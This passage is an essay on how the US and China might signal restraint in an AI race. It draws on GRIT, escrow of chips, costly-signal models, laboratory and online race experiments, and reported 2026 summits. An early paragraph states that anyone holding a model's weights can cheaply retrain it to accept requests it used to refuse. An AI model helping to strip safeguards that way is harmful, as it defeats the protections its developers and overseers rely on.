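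Publishing the specification for the model the US military uses would slow developers little, since they already write such documents and train models to follow them. A rival could read the specification but could not be sure that it described the model in use. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply retrain it to accept requests it used to refuse. The government could make this harder by limiting access to versions without those refusals, auditing their use and changing the specification only through a public process.

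A stronger version would make it impossible for any American AI to help conquer another country. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls such a step a *foreclosure guarantee* and finds several problems with it:

- A rival would have to know both that the AI systems it had seen were safe and that there were no others.
- An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that other people turned into weapons.
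- Each model would have to pass the rule on to the models it helped build. A rule that nobody could remove would also be dangerous if it contained a mistake.

Legal changes would be easier to check. Congress could require the President to consult it before any first strike, nuclear or not, meaning an attack intended to prevent retaliation. The wording would matter, because an attack by AI systems might be over in hours and involve no soldiers. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the President expected to last, more than a week. *Demonstrating Restraint* also proposes closing the exceptions that let a president keep covert operations from most of Congress and let the Pentagon tell only a few members about its most secret weapons programmes.

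These laws would not slow AI research, and Congress would need time to repeal them. But they might convince a rival that the United States was about to build the weapons they covered, and a president who expected a decisive victory might ignore them. The laws would still make a surprise attack harder to organise in secret, so they are more useful against a hasty decision to attack than a determined one.

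### Assets a state would lose by breaking its word

In *escrow*, an independent party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. American developers would use the chips remotely, so they would lose computing power only if the United States broke its promise and the host country seized or destroyed the chips.

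The promise is in the owner's interest if

value of the assets × chance of losing them ≥ gain from breaking the promise

Suppose breaking a promise would be worth $50 billion to the United States, and the host would have a 50% chance of destroying the chips before the United States could recover them. The chips would have to be worth at least $100 billion for the expected loss to offset the gain.

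The arrangement is therefore weakest for the promise most central to *Demonstrating Restraint*, which is not to use AI to destroy a rival's independence. World domination might be worth more to a state than any number of chips. A state with powerful AI might also become so rich that it no longer cared about losing the chips, or strong enough to take them back. The paper considers placing historical artefacts in escrow too, because AI could not make more of them.

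Escrow could work better for smaller promises, such as keeping evaluators in place or reporting incidents. On Gan's assumption about how compute affects research speed, a developer that forfeited 10% of its compute would slow down by about 5%. The penalty would be noticeable, but the developer would survive it if the host acted unfairly. The main practical problem is finding a host that both sides trust. No government appears to have placed AI chips in escrow in this way.

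*Demonstrating Restraint* describes two speculative devices. *Active shields* are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. *Automatic degradation* would destroy or lock important American assets if sensors detected an American first strike, so a false alarm could do enormous damage. According to the paper, the United States would be very unlikely to accept such arrangements today.

### Sharing discoveries in return for restraint

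The concessions described so far avoid strengthening the rival. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a bargain in which the leader deliberately strengthens the laggard. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. In return, the laggard stops working towards *transformative AI*, an advance powerful enough to change the balance between states. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

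The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. Both face fewer accidents because only the leader is testing new systems.

In the main example, each side has a 40% chance of making a discovery in each round if it does research, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI. Handing over one discovery costs the leader 0.45 per round, because it no longer has the only use of it. Losing the race instead of winning it costs 5 per round, about 11 times as much. The laggard's chance of winning an open race, calculated from the model's rules, helps to explain what each side does:

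| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Does the leader share? | Does the laggard hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | No | Yes |

Both sides have a reason to cooperate only when the gap is two discoveries, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather take its chance of winning. If it is three or more, the leader is confident enough to keep its discoveries to itself.

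On average, the leader needs ten more discoveries to reach transformative AI, so a gap of two discoveries is a fifth of the remaining distance. If the leader expected to finish in three years, that gap would be about seven months, close to the measured American lead over China. This match deserves little weight because Stafford and Trager chose their numbers for illustration. With other numbers, the bargain works over a wider range of gaps, at any large enough gap, or not at all.

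Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 per round to 1, the leader would not share, however large or small its lead, because it had less to fear from a race. Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage can therefore give a leader a reason to share, although it usually counts against concessions.

The model also complicates Anthropic's plan to build a lead of 12 to 24 months. A larger lead lets the United States pause for longer, but in the Goldilocks range it also makes the United States less willing to share. If China expected this, it would have less reason to accept the bargain.

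A leader could first unilaterally give away one older discovery and wait to see whether the laggard stopped its most dangerous work. If the laggard did not, the leader would lose exclusive use of that discovery and could stop sharing. But much of what the leader offered might be worth little to a laggard that was already copying the leader, as the follower does in Gan's model.

Paying the laggard to stop may work less well than sharing discoveries with it. As the leader pulls further ahead, it has less to fear from a race and less reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal from the start. When the leader shares discoveries, the gap stays the same, so the laggard can still threaten to resume the race.

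#### The nuclear precedent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a similar exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and other states promised to share civilian nuclear technology. The early American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and the superpowers added the promise to share technology before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

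About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager credit part of this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though they acknowledge evidence that civilian nuclear help can make a country more likely to seek weapons. One study they cite found that effect, but also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme. Civilian help therefore seems less risky when the recipient commits not to build weapons and accepts inspections.

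China would have more reason to object to such a bargain than most of those countries had, because it is one of the two leading competitors. If Salib is right that China won't accept permanent second place, it would reject the model's central condition, that only the leader reaches transformative AI.

### Pauses and compute limits for comparison

A short pause gives the rival no new technology, but it costs the leader research time and part of its lead.

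A limit on compute would also set a developer back, but more gradually. A developer that cut its research compute by 10% would be about 19 days behind after a year, on Gan's assumption. If it shut down whole data centres, outsiders could check the limit more easily than a promise to work slowly. If it only moved the chips to serving customers, outsiders would have to know what software the chips were running.

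Holding back a finished model gives up less capability than stopping research. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. Although this was not a concession, it shows that a company can withdraw a model quickly and in a way that customers everywhere can see. The company loses revenue while the model is unavailable, but it can continue its research and restore access later.

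### When openness reveals too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states face a trade-off between transparency and security. A state must reveal enough to prove it is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it helps a rival attack. They examine the problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War.

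An AI developer could reveal three kinds of dangerous information:

- **Methods:** a rival that inspects a model or its training might learn how to build a better one.
- **Weaknesses:** an incident report or evaluation might show attackers which safeguards fail.
- **Targets:** a full list of data centres would help a rival that wanted to sabotage or bomb them.

GRIT avoids part of this problem. Under a treaty, the rival can demand whatever evidence it needs to check compliance. A state that makes a unilateral concession chooses the step itself, so it can pick one it can prove without revealing much. For example, it can change a law in public while keeping its models secret.

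Evaluators can avoid revealing methods and weaknesses by keeping the details private, as METR did with the passages that Anthropic removed. Knowing these details makes evaluators targets for spies, but giving six more people employee-like access adds little risk at a company that already has thousands of employees.

A more technical approach is to check the chips instead of the people. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced the snapshots and that it obeyed a limit, such as a maximum amount of compute. Someone would also have to track the chips, so that a developer could not do forbidden training on chips that inspectors had never seen.

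Other proposals would build limits into the hardware so that chips would not run forbidden programs. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that this technology might take several years to develop, so it is unlikely to help with the first concessions in a race that people expect to speed up soon.

None of these methods prevents a state from exposing potential targets. To prove that it has no secret AI project, a state would have to account for most of its advanced chips, which means revealing roughly where they are. This matters more for smaller or hidden sites that a state keeps in reserve than for the largest data centres, which satellites can already see.

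A bargain between rivals may hold without complete proof of compliance. Stafford and Trager found that, for some parameter values, their bargain still holds when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. The same is true in a separate version where the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries. A laggard that already receives those discoveries may gain too little from secret research to justify its cost and the risk of an accident that would expose it. Stafford and Trager add that large-scale cheating would probably require hiring and purchases that outsiders would notice.

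## Whether a rival would believe a cheap concession and answer it

Concessions that give up little capability are fairly safe, but a rival may doubt that they mean anything. A government with hostile plans could also set up a hotline or publish some safety research, so a step that requires no sacrifice doesn't prove anything about a government's intentions. Giving up a lot of capability may be more convincing but less safe.

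### When a concession reveals intentions

A *costly signal* is an action that reveals a state's intentions because a state with different intentions would not find it worth taking. The political scientist Andrew Kydd applied the idea to reassurance in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, a *security seeker* would rather cooperate than take advantage of a trusting rival, while a *greedy* state would rather take advantage. Two states interact twice without knowing which kind the other is, risking part of the stakes the first time and the rest the second.

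A greedy state gives up more than a security seeker by cooperating the first time, because it passes up a chance to cheat that the security seeker didn't want. The first step must therefore put enough at stake that a greedy state would rather cheat at once than wait, but not so much that a security seeker can't take the risk.

A simplified example shows how narrow that range can be. Suppose 10 units are at stake in total, and one state goes first by exposing some of them. A greedy rival gains 3 for each unit on which it cheats, 1 for each unit on which both cooperate, and nothing once trust is gone. If the first step covers s units, the rival can expect:

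- **Cheating at once:** 3s
- **Cooperating first and cheating later:** s + 3 × (10 − s)

A greedy rival does better by cheating at once only if s is above 6, so a smaller step would not expose it. Suppose the state that goes first gains 2 for each unit of cooperation and loses 4 for each unit on which its rival cheats. If it sees a 60% chance that its rival is a security seeker, it can risk a first step of up to 7.5 units. At 50%, the limit falls to 5, so no step is both safe enough to take and large enough to expose a greedy rival.

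The small steps that GRIT begins with can still work without revealing anything. If the two states took ten equal steps of one unit each, a greedy rival would do best to cooperate nine times and cheat on the last. The state that went first would gain 18 from the nine honest exchanges and lose 4 on the tenth, for a net gain of 14, even though it had no reason to trust its rival.

The danger comes when one later step is worth much more than the others. A rival that expects to win a decisive strategic advantage can match every small concession until it has that advantage, so its good behaviour until then is weak evidence of what it will do next. Wheeler's objection to GRIT, that honesty over small matters doesn't guarantee honesty over large ones, is therefore strongest in a race that most people expect to be decisive.

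Some cheap concessions are credible because they would hurt a dishonest side much more than an honest one. An honest company that lets in outside evaluators loses some staff time, while a company hiding a dangerous model risks exposure. A rival can therefore learn something from this step even though it hardly slows an honest company down. A hotline doesn't provide this information, because it is equally easy for hostile and peaceful governments to set up.

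### Why a sacrifice already made proves little

A state might try to prove its good intentions by spending a lot of money or effort on reassurance. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, argues that this fails if the state is on course for a decisive strategic advantage. They divide signals by when the state pays and whether the cost depends on its later behaviour:

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on whether it keeps its promise |
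|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | *Sunk cost*, such as money spent on safety research | *Reducible cost*, such as chips in escrow |
| **Paid later** | *Instalment cost*, such as the yearly expense of hosting inspectors | *Tied hands*, such as a reputation lost by breaking a public promise |

The costs in the left-hand column don't change what a state will want to do once it has powerful AI. A rival could still learn about a state's intentions from them if restrained states were more willing than exploitative ones to accept them. Patell and Guest argue that exploitative states are the more willing, because they gain more from being trusted.

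Suppose a state's rival will launch a preventive war unless it trusts the state, and the state would lose 3 in that war. Being trusted is worth 3 to a restrained state because it avoids the war. An exploitative state avoids the same war and also expects to gain 7 by dominating its rival later, so being trusted is worth 10 to it.

If a state must give up 2 units of payoff to send a signal, both states still gain overall by sending it, so the rival learns nothing. If it must give up 5, only the exploitative state gains, so a rival that saw the signal would have reason to trust the sender less.

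The result differs from Kydd's because the exploitative state in this example has nothing to take until its AI is powerful enough, so it loses nothing by waiting. Kydd's greedy state gives up something when it cooperates, because it could cheat immediately.

How believable a concession is may also differ for companies. Anthropic's training delay immediately set back its own next model, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an equally expensive gift to a research institute would be.

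### A penalty for breaking the promise

A cost that a state pays mainly if it breaks its word works better. Suppose that a step costs 1 if the state keeps its promise and 12 if it breaks it. Compared with not being trusted, each state can expect:

| What the state does | Restrained state | Exploitative state |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to take the step | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it and keeps the promise | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
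| Takes it and breaks the promise | 3 − 12 = −9 | 10 − 12 = −2 |

In this example, with any penalty above 8, the exploitative state no longer gains by pretending to be restrained and then attacking. Both kinds of state do best by taking the step and keeping the promise, so the rival is safe even though the step doesn't necessarily reveal which kind it faces.

The step distinguishes restrained states from exploitative ones only if an exploitative state would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused. It might prefer to fight early if it feared that its rival would later build powerful AI too. Suppose this fear lowers the value of keeping the promise from 2 to −3. The exploitative state then refuses the step, and a rival can conclude that any state that takes it is restrained.

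For GRIT, the rival's safety matters more than its opinion of the other side. Osgood hoped concessions would change attitudes, but a well-designed penalty could protect a rival that remained suspicious.

### When power or leaders change

The penalty in the example has to still work in a future that may be very different, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. If powerful AI raised the gain from domination from 7 to 30, a penalty of 12 would no longer be enough. The penalty itself could also weaken, as with chips in escrow, and other countries could not easily punish a state that no longer needed them.

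Reputation is an especially unreliable basis for believing a concession. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a survey experiment that found that leaders' fear of public disapproval can make their assurances credible. But it argues that American voters probably wouldn't punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited.

A restrained government may also become aggressive later, because new leaders take over or the current ones find overwhelming power tempting. This is the *type shift problem*. The rival can tolerate this risk up to the same threshold as for launching a preventive attack, which was 20% if war would be a fifth as bad as being exploited.

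Suppose each new American administration had a 10% chance of being aggressive. The chance that at least one of the next two would be aggressive is 19%, and for the next three it is 27%. A signal that reveals only what today's leaders want could therefore lose its value after a few elections.

The paper goes too far in extending this conclusion to promises backed by a penalty. In its model, a large enough penalty deters an aggressive state, so it would also deter a state that became aggressive later. A change of leadership weakens the penalty's effect if the new leader values domination more than anyone expected, or finds a way to remove the penalty before breaking the promise, for example by repealing a law or bringing chips home from escrow.

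In all these examples, the rival is sure the state will gain a decisive advantage. A rival with doubts needs less reassurance. As before, it can multiply the chances that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it and that the United States would use it. If each is 60%, the combined chance is about 22%, slightly above the 20% limit. If a modest concession lowered the chance of use to 50%, the combined chance would fall to 18%, and the rival would hold back.

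A weak signal can therefore matter when the rival is close to its limit. A concession that gives up capability can also make the first state less likely to gain the advantage. If the rival can see that the concession is real, it then has less to fear, whatever it thinks of the first state's intentions.

### Laboratory tests of GRIT

From the 1970s, the psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested parts of GRIT in versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Participants played against a simulated opponent whose behavior the experimenters could control.

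In one experiment, 48 people played 30 rounds. The opponent cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After round ten, some participants received a note that said, in effect, "If you cooperate, I will." Others received a GRIT-style note, in which the opponent said it would cooperate because that was how both could score the most points. A third group received no note.

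Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one increased it more. The difference was largest in the last ten rounds, when the opponent always cooperated and participants could most easily have exploited that. This supports Osgood's advice to act without waiting for a promise. Amodei's proposal that companies limit their speed was closer to the conditional note, because it depended on others agreeing to do the same.

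Another experiment, with 96 people, tested whether GRIT still works when the rival can see a concession before deciding how to respond. Some participants chose before the simulated opponent, some at the same time and some after it. The opponent in the GRIT condition announced a conciliatory strategy and carried it out, but retaliated to some extent. The results supported the prediction that GRIT would produce more cooperation in all three orders of play, even when participants who chose second could exploit the opponent without risk.

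How firmly a side behaved beforehand also seems to matter. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation*, Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner (1976) had 60 women play against a simulated opponent. The participants first threatened the opponent with a ten-point penalty if it did not cooperate. When they imposed the penalty, the opponent took 0, 5, 10 or 20 points from them in return. The opponent later sent a series of honest promises to cooperate.

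Participants who had lost 10 points in an equal retaliation cooperated more in the first set of rounds with promises than those who had lost 5 or 20. This result from Lindskold and colleagues gives some support to the view that a conciliatory offer works best from a side that has shown it will answer attacks in proportion. A side may seem hostile if it has overreacted or weak if it has underreacted.

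These experiments test reciprocity under fairly favorable conditions. The players competed for points, the rules stayed the same from round to round, and nobody could win an advantage that ended the game. A participant who wrongly trusted the opponent lost a few points and could change strategy in the next round.

### An AI race in the laboratory

In a more recent experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) added a prize for finishing. They recruited 338 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person played a company racing one other company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round.

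A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The points earned in each round were:

| | Opponent plays safe | Opponent plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so the average length was nine. The company that had gone further won 100 points, or 50 if the two were level. But a company that won or drew could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of its choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

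Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that participants would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would help explain their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants played unsafely about as often with a maximum risk of 60% as with one of 90%.

The payoffs help explain why. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safely, a participant who also always plays safely draws and receives 59 points. A participant who plays unsafely once wins the whole prize and takes on only a ninth of the maximum risk. Their expected score is about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60%, and about 99 if it is 90%. One unsafe move was therefore very tempting in both cases, although the opponent could spoil the plan by answering with an unsafe move.

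In further, unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions, the opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of what a participant did next. If a participant had just played safely and the race was level, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. That would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafely to about 65%.

The same figure is mildly encouraging for a company that wants to go first, since participants were more likely to play safely after a safe move. But this is a correlation, and earlier events in the race could have influenced both players. Participants who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later, so an early concession might work better than one made after both sides are used to making unsafe choices.

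Participants who were behind generally took more risks. When both players had just played safely, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. The evidence for this effect is weaker, because it was barely statistically significant when the analysis accounted for participants' first choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). The pattern also reversed slightly for participants who had just played unsafely against a safe opponent.

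If companies and countries behave the same way, a leader can expect less reciprocation from a rival that is far behind. This complicates the advice to build a large lead and then offer a concession, because a larger lead lets the leader concede more but also gives the follower more reason to keep rushing.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled which strategies would spread if players copied successful ones. When the maximum risk was 90%, the best strategy was to begin safely and then copy the opponent. At 60%, it was to begin unsafely and then copy the opponent. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's result that going first is worthwhile when the danger is high enough, but here the danger is to the player who takes the risk. The experiment did not include a disaster that harmed both players.

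### How great powers have answered each other

In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman found that the United States, the Soviet Union and China reciprocated one another's behaviour between 1948 and 1989, and that cooperative initiatives could be effective. Relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back".

Reciprocity is hard to identify in such records. A government that is friendly this month may be friendly next month out of habit, whatever its rival does. It may also act on what it expects its rival to do, which can make its response seem to come before the rival's action. Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, compared these explanations and criticised earlier studies for measurement errors and for focusing on the two superpowers and neglecting China.

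If habit strongly shapes a rival's behavior, the rival may take a long time to respond to a concession, which supports Osgood's advice in GRIT to keep making concessions without an immediate answer. A state in the Cold War could usually wait that long, but an AI developer with a six-month lead may not be able to wait for a slow bureaucracy to change course.

A follow-up article, *Great-Power Cooperation under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), used these findings to build a formal model of U.S.-China relations. As its title suggests, it treats reciprocity between great powers as limited. A government planning a series of concessions should therefore expect some partial responses and setbacks, and should not take each one as proof that the rival is hostile.

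A concession to one rival can also affect third parties. During the Cold War, an American gesture towards China could worry Moscow. In AI, an American company's concession to its domestic competitors may affect China's judgment of the United States, and a concession between governments may change how companies compete. The historical studies don't measure these effects for AI, but they give reason to be careful with two-player models.

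### From players to governments

Neither kind of evidence closely matches an AI race. Psychology experiments in Lindskold's time usually relied on students, who didn't have to explain lost points to voters, generals or shareholders. The 2026 experiment had a wider pool, with 44% of participants from South Africa and 11% from Poland, but none of them was running a real company.

Governments also know less about what a rival has done than participants in the AI race experiment, who saw their opponent's last move and exact position on the screen. The United States and Russia could not agree on what "central storage" of warheads meant, and nobody can measure a rival's AI capability precisely. If reciprocity depends on recognising a concession, governments will probably reciprocate less reliably than the participants did.

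On the other hand, Osgood's theory is about how people think under stress, and people make decisions for governments. Sometimes those people are just a president and a few advisers, who may have strong personal reactions. The laboratory results also point in the same direction as the historical ones, so reciprocity is less likely to be just a peculiarity of games.

The experiments are therefore much more useful for choosing between ways of making an offer, such as announcing a concession unconditionally or demanding one in return, than for predicting whether Beijing or Washington would give up a possible decisive advantage. *Three-Way Street* fills part of this gap because it studies real great powers. But for much of its period the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, so neither could expect to gain permanent control by cheating once.

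### How Washington answered the September appeals

The American government gave little encouragement to the company leaders who called for slower development in September 2026. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who warned of things that would not happen. He said he favoured "guardrails" but wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, according to the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress would not lead the regulation of AI safety.

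According to Qi, Johnson added two days later that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said companies should be accountable for what they create, but he too stressed the need to stay ahead of China.

On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to climate change, which he called a hoax. Al Jazeera's report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for not working with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

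Stafford and Trager's model predicts this attitude from a leader with a comfortable advantage, which would rather keep its discoveries than trade them for restraint. This makes it hard to rely on leaders to go first, because a clear leader may see the least need for a concession even though it can make one more safely than anyone else.

### Why Chinese commentators saw containment

China's Foreign Ministry also responded to the appeals with criticism. On 14 September, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper the global governance of AI. Guo called on all parties to develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit, but did not offer to slow down.

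Several Chinese commentators thought the appeals were an attempt to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that American companies had become nervous about the rapid progress of Chinese models. Ma predicted no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about AI risk an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

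Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, objected more generally, telling Chen that countries should not use AI governance to lock in existing advantages or limit other countries' development. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Qi that Americans assume other countries will treat them the way Americans would treat other countries.

Global Times is a state newspaper that chooses whom to quote, so these comments are better evidence of the message Beijing wanted to send than of what Chinese leaders privately believed. They also suit a country that is behind and would lose out if the current ranking were frozen.

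Still, the commentators had some reason to be suspicious. Amodei had asked the United States to tighten its controls on chip exports and to act against Chinese companies that copy American models. He also wanted any slowdown in democratic countries to preserve their lead over China. Combining an offer of shared safety with these measures broke Osgood's rule against mixing conciliation with threats, and a Chinese reader could reasonably have paid more attention to the threats.

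The theory of costly signals leads to a similar conclusion. An equal slowdown preserves the leader's lead, so a leader could have made the appeal either to contain China or because it feared a catastrophe, and China could learn little from it. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its own training was more informative, and it partly contradicted Ma's prediction. But Anthropic also wanted to keep the American lead, so other American companies could learn more from the delay than Beijing could.

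A private company may find it difficult to reassure a foreign government at all. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Observers who think this way may also see a company's appeal as government policy and judge its sincerity by Washington's export controls, which the company doesn't set.

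The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the White House while Trump resisted them. Cooperation on safety could help a follower by slowing the leader or giving the follower access to the leader's methods, so China could want it whether it was worried about AI or merely wanted to catch up. Xi's calls for cooperation are therefore no better evidence of his motives than Amodei's appeal was of his.

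### What the two summits produced

The Washington summit led to several modest agreements, even though Trump refused to slow down. Besides the channel for AI incidents, the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which were to begin by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Analysts told CBS that the summit had produced no major breakthrough, but that its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

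Before the next meeting, Bessent said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, says he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they disagreed as they had in September. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for AI to remain under human control. They did agree that humans should be involved in major military decisions that use AI.

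The table gives a rough judgment of what these steps could tell each side about the other:

| Step | Cost to a peaceful state | Extra cost to a hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Very little | None unless it has to report something |
| Regular dialogue | Officials' time | Very little |
| Military crisis communications | Very little | Some, if it wants to keep its rival confused |
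| Exchange of testing practices | Some knowledge | Little, since it chooses what to share |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Perhaps some speed in combat | Little, since nobody can easily check |

These steps reduce the chance of an accidental conflict, which is valuable even if they reveal little about intentions. Regular talks may also help when leadership changes, because each new government has to renew its assurances and its rival can watch for a change in tone. But a state that planned to exploit a future advantage could agree to everything in the table.

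Neither government made a clear unilateral concession on AI for the other to answer. They negotiated the steps together, so the autumn's diplomacy does not directly test GRIT. The closest example was between companies, when Altman matched Amodei's promise on evaluators, but a competitor that copies a step requiring little sacrifice may not copy one that requires a lot.

Washington also kept its cooperation with China separate from the race. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced chip limits that covered overseas data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. After the meeting, Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne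 expects them to discuss unresolved tariff issues.
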